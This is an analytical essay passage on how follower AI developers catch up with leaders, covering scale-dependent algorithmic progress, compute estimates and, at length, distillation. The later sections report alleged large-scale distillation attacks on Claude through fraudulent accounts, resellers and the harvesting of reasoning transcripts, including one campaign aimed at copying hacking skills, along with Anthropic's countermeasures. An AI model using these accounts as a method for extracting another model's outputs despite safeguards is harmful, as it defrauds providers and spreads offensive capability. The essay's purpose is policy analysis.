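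The last objection is that governments would do more good by spending the money on getting people to use AI. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, an article published by WiredGov (2026), argues that widespread use of AI often matters at least as much as having a slightly stronger model. It makes an exception for some military uses, but predicts that models nearly as good as the best will be good enough for manufacturing, healthcare and shipping.

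Advocates reply that wider use makes a shutdown more harmful. A hospital that has reorganised its work around a foreign model can't easily go back to its old methods. This is a good reason to prepare a fallback, but a weaker reason to train a model from scratch, since the hospital could switch to an open-weight model already tested and set up on local computers. Governments would do well to pay for this kind of fallback first, because it is cheap and works with any model.

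If good open-weight models stop appearing, a country that has waited until then to train its own will have few engineers who know how. That is a reason to keep a small team training models, even if they are no better than the ones people can download.

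## Whether better algorithms help small developers as much as large ones

Some methods, such as the Transformer, save more compute in larger training runs, so they widen the gap between small and large developers even when every paper is public. If most progress has come from such methods, small developers gain much less from other people's research than the leaders do.

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, and most estimates assume the same rate for all developers. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate the rate at about sixfold a year, with estimates ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold. They had too little data to test whether the rate differs between small and large training runs.

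### Fixed and growing savings

Suppose one new method halves the compute needed for any run. A second method cuts it by a factor of two for a run of 10²² FLOP, and that factor doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The table shows how much compute the old method would have needed to get the same result.

| Compute used (FLOP) | Equivalent with the fixed saving | Equivalent with the growing saving |
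|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10²² |
| 10²³ | 2 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²³ |
| 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |

If a leader uses 10²⁵ FLOP and a follower uses 10²⁴, the fixed saving leaves the leader's advantage at tenfold, while the growing saving raises it to 20-fold. The growing saving also raises the leader's advantage over a university group with 10²² FLOP from 1,000-fold to 8,000-fold. The group can't foresee this, because both methods perform equally well in its own tests.

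### Where eleven years of savings came from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which kind of saving has mattered more. (Gundlach also led the meek-models paper.) They started from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

The researchers first ran ablation experiments, which remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced individual components with older ones, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

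| Modern component | Saving over the older version |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer's work instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| Optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters) | 1.67-fold |
| Way of encoding a token's position | 1.44-fold |
| Activation function (a step inside each feed-forward network) | 1.17-fold |
| Schedule for the size of training steps | Less than 1.05-fold |

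These savings overlap. Multiplying the separate results for everything except the optimizer predicts a 3.55-fold saving, but when the team reversed all four changes at once, the difference was only 1.33-fold. All the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer, saved only 7.9-fold at this size. Adding published estimates for better data, tokenizers and mixtures of experts raised the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times smaller than 22,000.

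The team then trained whole families of models, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, to see how the savings changed with size. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. After subtracting the part of the loss that no model can avoid, they fitted these curves for training compute C:

LSTM: avoidable loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

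Transformer: avoidable loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows, so its advantage grows too. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an avoidable loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. A Transformer with 2017-style components had a scaling exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, so the later refinements reduced the compute needed by roughly the same factor at every size.

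A better way to divide a compute budget between model size and training data also saves more as the budget grows. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on a bigger model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should increase parameters and training data about equally. For a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of a notable model in 2023, the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use give about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens under the old rule, and about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens under the new one. The new rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at that budget and about 7 at 10²³ FLOP, but only 1.2 at 10²⁰, where the old rule was nearly right.

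Extended to 2023 budgets, the estimates come to this:

| Change | Saving at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Does it grow with the run? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | Yes |
| Better split between parameters and data | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| Mixtures of experts and smaller refinements | 2.6-fold | Treated as fixed |
| All together | 3,360-fold | Mostly |

The two growing savings make up 88% of the total, measured in logarithms so that the factors can be added. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same advances reduce the compute needed only about 20-fold. The paper credits better hardware with a 32-fold gain over ten years, so developers working at that size gained more from cheaper chips than from better algorithms.

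### How much a follower loses

A run of 10¹⁶ FLOP is hundreds of millions of times smaller than GLM-5's pretraining, and no company trying to catch up works at that scale. On the fitted curves, each tenfold cut in compute reduces the saving from the Transformer by a little more than half. A developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute in 2023 would therefore still have gained roughly 1,500-fold, against the leaders' 3,360-fold.

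The gap in results also grew only moderately. A developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would have had 17% more avoidable loss with LSTMs, and has 24% more with Transformers. This is a real disadvantage, but it came from one change that every serious developer has since adopted. The finding matters more for universities than for companies like Zhipu or Mistral.

The totals are also very uncertain. Training the largest Transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the six-operations rule, so the 2023 estimate extrapolates to about 65,000 times as much compute. If the true difference between the two exponents were up to a quarter smaller or larger, the total could range from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so the experiments may understate how well LSTMs can perform.

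When an algorithm's saving grows with the size of the training run, a leading developer can also appear to be improving its algorithms when it is only buying more chips. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a company trained the same kind of mixture-of-experts model every year, with a budget that grew at the historical rate, the model's efficiency would grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer. A follower whose runs stayed the same size would not show this apparent progress.

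Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates the effect from figures in the paper's first version, which ran to 2025. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months with budgets growing as they did, but about every 13 months with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of the gain at that fixed scale came from the Transformer.

### Better data may favour small developers

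Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured progress directly at a small scale. They combined open model recipes and open datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP. Moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one reduced the compute needed for a given test score 3.7-fold, and the same change in datasets reduced it 12-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* had already suggested that better data might account for most of what people call algorithmic progress.

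Together, the newer recipes and data improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, much less than the 2.8-fold that the meek-models paper assumed. If a developer's spending never grows and chips give it 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, the slower rate means it needs about 35 months to increase its effective compute tenfold, instead of 20.

But better data may help small developers more than leaders. A small model can absorb only so much, so it helps to choose its text carefully. A large model can make use of poorer text, and it needs so much text that strict filtering may leave too little. Forethought cites a paper that found that filtering helped less as compute grew, and eventually did harm. Anyone can also download the datasets that Patel and Han used, whereas leaders keep their private data to themselves.

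Other improvements favour large runs. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixtures of experts as a fixed twofold saving, but Forethought points to two other papers in which the saving grows with compute. One estimates a sevenfold saving at 10²² FLOP, the other a twentyfold saving at 10²⁰. Patel and Han add that much work on model design was meant to make huge runs possible, such as by keeping training stable. Such work looks almost worthless in a small run that could never have failed in this way.

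### What 809 models show

Mertens and colleagues studied finished models instead of running experiments. (Neil Thompson of MIT is an author of both studies.) They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for guessing. They then fitted this regression:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

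The log-odds of a score p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is 0 for a score of 50% and about 1.39 for 80%. Log-odds account for scores rising more slowly as they approach 100%. The period term captures methods that the whole field shares. The developer term captures whatever makes one company's models consistently better than their compute predicts, which might be secret techniques, good data or skilled engineers. The remainder is specific to each model.

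Dividing any of these terms by 0.79 and raising 10 to the resulting power converts it into a compute factor. The period term for the newest models is 0.69, which gives the 7.5-fold shared gain. Models from October 2023 to June 2024 already showed all of this gain. Progress may have continued since then within the margin of error, but the data don't show the steady yearly improvement that followers would like to count on.

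Compute mattered most at the frontier. Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, scored 30.2%, and GPT-4.5, the best of the last, scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. GPT-4.5 used an estimated 5,000 times as much compute, which alone predicts a rise of 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the developers added 0.3, but relative to Llama 2, GPT-4.5 scored 1.3 log-odds lower than its compute and developer would predict. By this accounting, compute explains 77% of the older model's performance and 88% of the newer one's.

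Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, and 47% is not explained by any factor in the analysis. Many of the models are variants of the same base model, and further tuning can change a score without adding much compute.

The estimated developer factors, relative to small developers, range from 2.3 for DeepSeek to about 61 for Microsoft and Nvidia. The Chinese company 01.AI has a factor of about 23, OpenAI about 10 and Anthropic about 9, but the margins of error for OpenAI and Anthropic are so wide that neither may have any advantage. So these figures give little reason to think that the leaders stay ahead because of secret techniques.

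Models from the same developer vary almost as much in efficiency. After allowing for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

### What a tenfold deficit costs

The regression gives a rough price for having less compute. Suppose a leader's model scores 80%. A follower with the same methods and a tenth of the compute would have a log-odds lower by 0.79:

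1.39 − 0.79 = 0.60, which corresponds to a score of about 64%

The loss may be smaller near the frontier. Among the larger models from major developers, the coefficient is 0.47 instead of 0.79, which would put the follower at about 71%.

A follower could make up the difference by being ten times as efficient. Models from the same company can differ in efficiency by more than that, so a follower's best model can beat a leader's disappointing one. Beating the leader's best model is harder, because the leader can also train several models and release the best one.

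Mertens and colleagues also tested whether compute had become more valuable over time, as it would if new methods favoured large runs. The coefficient rose from 0.64 for the oldest models to 0.80 for the newest, but the rise could easily be due to chance, so the test gives no firm evidence that the methods developers adopted between 2022 and 2025 helped the leaders more. This is compatible with what Gundlach and colleagues found, since both of their large, scale-dependent changes came before 2022.

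### Problems with the compute figures

These results depend on knowing how much compute each model used, which companies rarely disclose. The figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is based on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. It is eight times the estimate for xAI's Grok 4, which came out later. But even if GPT-4.5 used only a tenth of that amount, compute would still account for 2.1 points of the 2.5-point rise.

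The study's compute figures for mixture-of-experts models have a more serious problem. The study gives DeepSeek-V3 about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches a calculation using all the model's parameters. Using only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about one-eighteenth as much.

The error matters in the study's check without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, where V3 replaces GPT-4.5 as the best model. That check attributes 1.5 points of the 1.8-point improvement from Llama 2 70B to V3 to compute. With the lower count, V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which would explain about 0.5 points, or roughly a quarter of the improvement. So the study probably underestimates DeepSeek's efficiency and how much a skilled follower can do with few chips.

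The developer factors also include the benefit of distillation, which means training a model to imitate a larger one, and this makes some companies look more inventive than they were. Google's Flan UL2 was the first model from a major developer to score 15%, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later passed that score with 50 times less compute. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original. The 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP listed for Minitron would cover only about 100 billion tokens, so it can't include the training of the larger model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation also explains most of the threefold yearly drop in the cost of running a model of a given ability.

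### Reinforcement learning could go either way

Neither study covers large-scale RL. Gundlach and colleagues cover innovations only through 2023. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they could not count the compute the models used for reasoning. When they added these models back, progress at the frontier looked somewhat less dependent on scale, though compute remained the largest factor.

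Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably favours large models, partly because a model can learn only from problems it sometimes solves, but it finds no conclusive evidence. A strong model that solves a problem once in ten attempts has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. For a weak model that solves it once in a thousand attempts, the chance is 1.6%, and nearly all the compute is wasted.

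A follower can avoid some of this waste by starting with easier problems, and it can start from a strong open-weight model instead of its own. Even V3, which was trained cheaply, was a good enough starting model for R1. If RL mainly requires a good enough starting model, that requirement shuts out very small developers but doesn't necessarily hurt those with a tenth of the leaders' compute.

### What it costs to find a new method

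Small developers could also invent their own methods. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied how much compute that takes in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He wanted to know whether governments could slow progress by limiting researchers' compute. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute used for the experiments in the original papers.

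Training all the models in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would cost roughly $90 at the rate that puts GLM-5's pretraining at $15 million. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training because they do the same calculation faster, although testing some of them took many chips at once. Barnett found that a limit equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have allowed about half of the experiments, as would a limit of eight H100 chips. He concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

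The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The papers mostly leave out failed experiments, and they don't include the later work of showing that a method holds up in large models. DeepSeek's eight published trial runs alone took about 9,000 times as much compute as the Transformer paper. Barnett also had no access to the methods of closed labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A few innovations account for most of the gains, so half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress.

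Barnett's limits could also exaggerate the harm, because researchers with less compute would have designed smaller experiments. But the compute used to develop a new method, excluding methods that used almost none, grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips got cheaper. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A well-funded follower could afford that, but not many times over, and most university groups could not afford it.

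The search for better algorithms is harder still because a method that barely helps in a small training run, or even hurts, may be very valuable in a large one. A developer without the chips for a large run may discard such a method.

### Whether scaling shaped the algorithms

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) accept that past progress in algorithms favoured large runs, but raise the possibility that this happened only because developers wanted to make large runs. Their paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is about AI systems that speed up AI research.

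They start with an extreme case, in which capability depends on algorithm quality A and training compute T:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If A is 10 and two developers have 100 and 1,000 units of compute, their capabilities are 1,000 and 10,000, a ratio of 10 to 1. If A rises to 1,000, their capabilities become 10,000 and 1,000,000, a ratio of 100 to 1. The smaller developer has the same algorithms but lacks the compute to use them fully. Under these assumptions, smaller developers could fall further behind even if know-how spread perfectly.

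But researchers look for methods that suit the compute they expect to have, which economists call directed technical change. Leading companies increased their budgets several-fold a year, so they had little reason to look for methods that only help small runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if compute stopped growing, researchers might find methods that make ever better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Barnett likewise expects strict limits would push researchers towards methods that need less compute.

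There is little evidence that better algorithms help small developers more than large ones. DeepSeek, which was short of chips, found ways to save memory and calculation, but they also work in large models. Careful data filtering may help small developers more, if its benefit really does fade in large training runs. Chinese developers who lose access to overseas chips now have more reason to look for efficient methods. These will narrow the gap only if they do little for large runs, because otherwise the leaders can adopt them too.

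## How much of the catching up rests on distillation

Distillation favours followers more clearly than better algorithms do, because a leader can adopt almost any technique that a follower publishes but has no stronger model to learn from. It is also the most disputed way of catching up. American officials believe it is the main reason Chinese models have come so close to American ones, while people who know the Chinese developers' work say it is only one of several reasons.

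### How one model learns from another

In distillation, the model that imitates is the student, and the model it learns from is the teacher. A developer that has the teacher's weights can run the teacher itself and see what probability it gives to every possible next token. Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra a probability of 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while the student gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce this sum over all the possible next tokens:

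loss = −Σ teacher's probability × ln(student's probability)

In the example the loss is 0.74. Its minimum is 0.38, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The student learns that Canberra is the best answer and that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Melbourne. The method is simplest when both models use the same tokenizer, because otherwise their lists of tokens don't match.

Customers of a closed model usually get only the text it writes, so a developer collects the teacher's answers and fine-tunes the student on them, as it would on answers from people. The student's loss is −ln(0.5), or 0.69, if the teacher wrote "Canberra", and 0.92 if it wrote "Sydney". The student never sees the teacher's probabilities, but over many answers the three cities come up in about those proportions, and the average loss is again 0.74. The student learns roughly the same thing from written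 answers, but it needs more of them. Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for this second method, but most people use it. The dispute over Chinese models is mainly about this method.

The teacher's reasoning is more useful to the student than its final answers, because it shows how to break a problem into steps and recover from a mistake. Anthropic calls transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable data for distillers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. This is one reason the leading companies try to hide the full reasoning and show customers a summary.

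A follower can also use a strong model to write practice problems for reinforcement learning, or to grade its own model's attempts at them. This saves the follower the work of building those tasks or graders, even though its model isn't imitating the strong model's answers.

### What DeepSeek's student models learned

DeepSeek tested distillation with its own reasoning model, R1, by fine-tuning several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 examples that R1 had produced. The Economist, in the article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reported that one small student model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

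The table compares R1 with four of its students, using scores collected by Epoch AI. AIME is a difficult competition for American high-school students, MATH is a larger set of mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
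| Student | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student kept most of the teacher's score on MATH, but very little of the teacher's advantage over guessing on GPQA. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. The student's 33.8% is 8.8 points above that, while R1's score is 46.5 points above it, more than five times the student's margin.

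The results on the two tests probably differ because many MATH problems need the same few methods, which a student model can pick up from worked examples, while GPQA also needs facts from physics, chemistry and biology. A small model has less room to store facts, and 800,000 examples can cover only some of them. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's small "mini" models, which it treats as distilled from larger ones, also tend to do worse on tasks that depend on recalling knowledge.

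MATH is also too easy to separate the better models. The distilled models with 7 and 14 billion parameters score about one point apart on MATH but 14 points apart on AIME. MATH scores alone would suggest that distillation had transferred nearly all of the teacher model's ability.

The training itself cost almost nothing. Epoch AI puts the data needed to distil R1 at around 4 billion tokens. By the six-operations rule, training the 32-billion-parameter student on that much text takes

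6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10⁹ ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

which would cost about $1,700 at the rate that puts GLM-5's pretraining at $15 million. A developer that had to buy the text would pay far more for it than for the training. Anthropic's Fable model costs $50 per million output tokens, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), so 4 billion tokens would come to $200,000. That is still cheap for a start-up that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on research.

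But these costs leave out the pretraining, which Alibaba had already paid for. The results also depend heavily on the size of the student model. A follower that wants to use distillation to get close to the frontier needs a large, well-trained model to distil into, so it still needs compute or somebody else's open weights.

### How much compute distillation saves

To work out how much compute distillation saves, Epoch AI estimated the pretraining compute a model would normally need to match the distilled students' scores. The students reached their GPQA scores with several times less compute, and their MATH scores with at least a hundred times less. Because the saving varies so much between tests, Epoch AI also looked for distilled models that had kept their abilities across many tests.

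It found two cases. The first is Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers also used methods other than distillation, so distillation can explain at most that sixfold saving. The second is OpenAI's mini models. Their speed suggests that they have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. On some tests, though, the mini models do quite a bit worse.

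Olmo 3 saved on training data and the mini models saved on parameters, and neither saving is easy to convert into compute. Epoch AI therefore has little confidence in its guess of a several-fold saving. It also warns that developers may tune distilled models to do well on particular tests, which would make the saving look larger than it is.

### What Anthropic alleges

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within a day.

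That month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. In June, Anthropic wrote to senators and White House officials, accusing operators linked to Alibaba of distilling Claude through nearly 29 million exchanges, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

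The numbers in Anthropic's September report on misuse were much larger. The last column shows each total divided by the length of the period, assuming that Alibaba's and Moonshot's campaigns lasted all three months.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges (millions) | Exchanges per day (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | 151 | 1,640 |
| Moonshot | May–July | 23 | 250 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 | 860 |
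| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 | 200 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 0.4 | 20 |

The total is about 190 million, and Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of it. DeepSeek's share looks small partly because Anthropic counted only two weeks. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the data to help train versions 3.5 to 3.7 of its Qwen models. Anthropic also accuses SenseTime, another Chinese company, of buying recorded conversations with Claude from resellers. It says MiniMax secretly set up a resale service, apparently to collect such conversations.

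Not every exchange became a training example. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and shown those customers its answers. It could say only that Moonshot saved at least some of them. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Some developers also had Claude grade their models' answers, write training tasks or help build their software, which is useful but isn't imitation. So although exchanges rose from 16 million to 190 million, Chinese models didn't necessarily learn twelve times as much from Claude. But even a small part of 190 million is a lot compared with the 800,000 examples used to train the R1 students.

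Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have got about 100 billion tokens from Claude by early 2026, 25 times what it takes to distil R1. It agrees with the researcher Nathan Lambert that this much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training.

Anthropic is an interested party, as it is in the debate over export controls. It wants Congress to outlaw large-scale distillation, and it argued in February that people wrongly take the rapid progress of Chinese developers as evidence that the controls don't work. If much of that progress came from distilling Claude, the controls look more effective. Few other organisations can see the requests, and Anthropic did not publish them, so outsiders can't check how it decided which company was behind each account.

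The allegations also focus on how much data the companies took and include little information about how much it helped. Anthropic reports that its own experiments produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and long multi-step tasks with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but gives no figures.

### Evidence from outside the company

On 8 September 2026, two days before Anthropic published its report, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation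 "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

That is a much stronger claim than the volume of data supports. Billions of tokens are plenty for fine-tuning, but Zhipu pretrained GLM-5 on 27 trillion. The companies also published their own designs and training methods, such as DeepSeek's attention technique, that they could not have copied from a closed model's answers. The agencies may have better evidence that they can't release, but the public evidence shows only that the companies wanted the data badly. It doesn't show how far they would have got without it.

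In November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one of the papers, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and built 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training smaller Qwen models on it.

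This evidence is harder to dispute, since the researchers described the work themselves. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team can pay for an expensive query once and train on the answer as often as it likes. Most of the examples involve small models and modest amounts of data, so although they show that distillation is ordinary practice in China, they don't show how much it contributed to the best Chinese models.

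The Economist adds that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence of deliberate distillation than it sounds, because the web is full of chatbot-written text and a model could pick up such habits from it in pretraining.

### How China has responded

Babu reports in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to questions about the February allegations. The Chinese Embassy in Washington has denied similar accusations from the American government and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", TechRadar reported.

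Other Chinese officials have defended distillation itself. At talks in Chengdu in July, they told American officials that it was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. On 1 August, an article in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, called distillation a legitimate practice that keeps AI development open, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven.

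Distillation is not illegal, and American companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Anthropic and OpenAI object to people using their models' outputs to build competing models, which their terms of service restrict. Anthropic also objects to the false identities and stolen payment details behind many of the accounts used to collect those outputs. The Economist reports that few Chinese researchers think training on American models is unethical, since the leading companies built their own systems on text taken from the internet for free.

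The Chinese government encourages distillation in official documents as a way to put small, cheap models into factories, but Reuters found none in which it told companies to distil American models. Some developers have asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its outputs, which suggests they do not think the government has already approved everything they do.

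### How far behind followers would be without it

Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that the lag of Chinese models could almost double without distillation. The Economist, which reported the estimate, put the lag at about three to six months.

If the leaders' effective compute grows 14-fold a year, the rate implied by Gundlach and colleagues, three extra months are equivalent to 1.9 times as much compute and six extra months to 3.7 times as much. If Khan is right, distillation saves slightly less than that, reducing the compute needed by a factor of roughly two to four. This is close to Epoch AI's guess, but both estimates are informal and the conversion depends on the growth rate.

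A saving of that size would leave much of the catching up unexplained. If a developer had a tenth of the leaders' compute and distillation tripled its effective compute, it would still have to make up another factor of about three to match them. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that progress also came from engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Distillation may matter more for particular skills. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu ran a campaign to copy the hacking abilities of American models before releasing GLM-5.3. According to The Tribune, an American government testing centre later judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks. That fits the R1 experiment, where distillation helped most with skills that can be taught through worked examples. But it is unclear how much distillation contributed, because Zhipu also built its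 own hacking challenges and nobody has tested a version of GLM-5.3 trained without the American models' answers.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Some observers compare China's developers to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but can't overtake it. Distillation has this limit because its loss is lowest when the student behaves exactly like the teacher, so a perfect student would only match the teacher and would make the same mistakes.

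The argument holds only when the student model purely imitates its teacher. Suppose a teacher solves 60% of a set of math problems. A developer that knows the correct answers can discard the failed solutions and train the student only on the successful ones, and the student may then solve more than 60%. A developer can also combine teachers with different strengths. These methods can make a student better than its teacher on some tasks, but they work best where someone can check the answers.

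Timing is harder to overcome. A follower can distil a model only once it can use it, and by then the leader may be training the next one. Restricted access makes this worse. Anthropic has not seen any attempts to distil its Mythos models, which only selected customers can use.

To surpass the teacher in general, a follower needs large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) of its own. Distillation reduces the compute this takes, because RL wastes most of its compute on a model that hardly ever succeeds, and distilled examples can raise the success rate before RL begins. The follower still needs compute for the attempts, as well as tasks and software to run them on. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some Chinese labs distilled from Claude instead of building such infrastructure, "just to be fast".

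The habit of relying on distillation may be a greater danger than any mathematical limit on the method. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who trained a Qwen model on o1's answers warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, made a related point in July 2024, saying that China would "forever be a follower" unless it moved from imitation to originality.

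### ByteDance gives it up

In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, told the company's AI division to stop distilling other developers' models. According to a paraphrase by the Chinese outlet LatePost, he reasoned that distillation only reproduced what Claude could already do, and would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap without ever overtaking the leaders. Zhang acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind by not distilling. ByteDance can afford to fall behind for a while because it has other income, but a start-up with a weak model may not survive long enough to benefit from the same choice.

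The Information gave a different motive, that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House. Both may be true.

The July ban also extended an earlier rule to every model that ByteDance had not built. According to AI Under Heaven, ByteDance had forbidden its staff to distil closed models since 2023, and had distilled from OpenAI's products before that. ByteDance isn't among the developers in Anthropic's September report or the six that the American agencies named, which suggests that it had largely kept to the earlier rule.

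That makes ByteDance a useful comparison. If distillation saves a lot of compute, a company that avoids it should need more compute for the same results. Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro is inefficient for its size. But it thinks the same of xAI's Grok models, so inefficiency can have other causes.

### The defences of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026 American companies made distillation harder, which creates a near-natural experiment. On 12 October Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the data harvested from Claude by 90–99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic had restricted access to Claude's reasoning, added filters that recognise attempts to extract it, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. OpenAI has also done more to detect distillation.

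Anthropic measured the 90–99% fall itself, in tokens of reasoning extracted from its own platform. It doesn't know how long the defences will last, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. If a developer that once collected 100 billion tokens now gets 1 to 10 billion, it may still have the 4 billion it takes to distil a model like R1, though probably not enough to cover every skill it wants.

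The cost to Anthropic is uncertain too. The Economist wrote that the company might give up about 5–7% of its revenue. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives the same figure as the share of 2026 revenue that Anthropic estimates came from customers who broke its terms of service. Much of that revenue probably came from people who broke the rules for reasons other than distillation, such as ordinary users in China who bought access through resellers, so the figure is closer to an upper limit on the loss than a measurement of it. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of the year, and 5–7% of that is $1.7–2.3 billion, several times what MiniMax and Zhipu together spent on research and development in the first half.

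Anthropic also says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Each trillion would be worth $50 million at Fable's price for output. Legitimate customers are affected too. Anthropic says its filters wrongly block fewer than one request in a thousand, but it has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September, and some developers have had to rewrite software that relied on the old rules.

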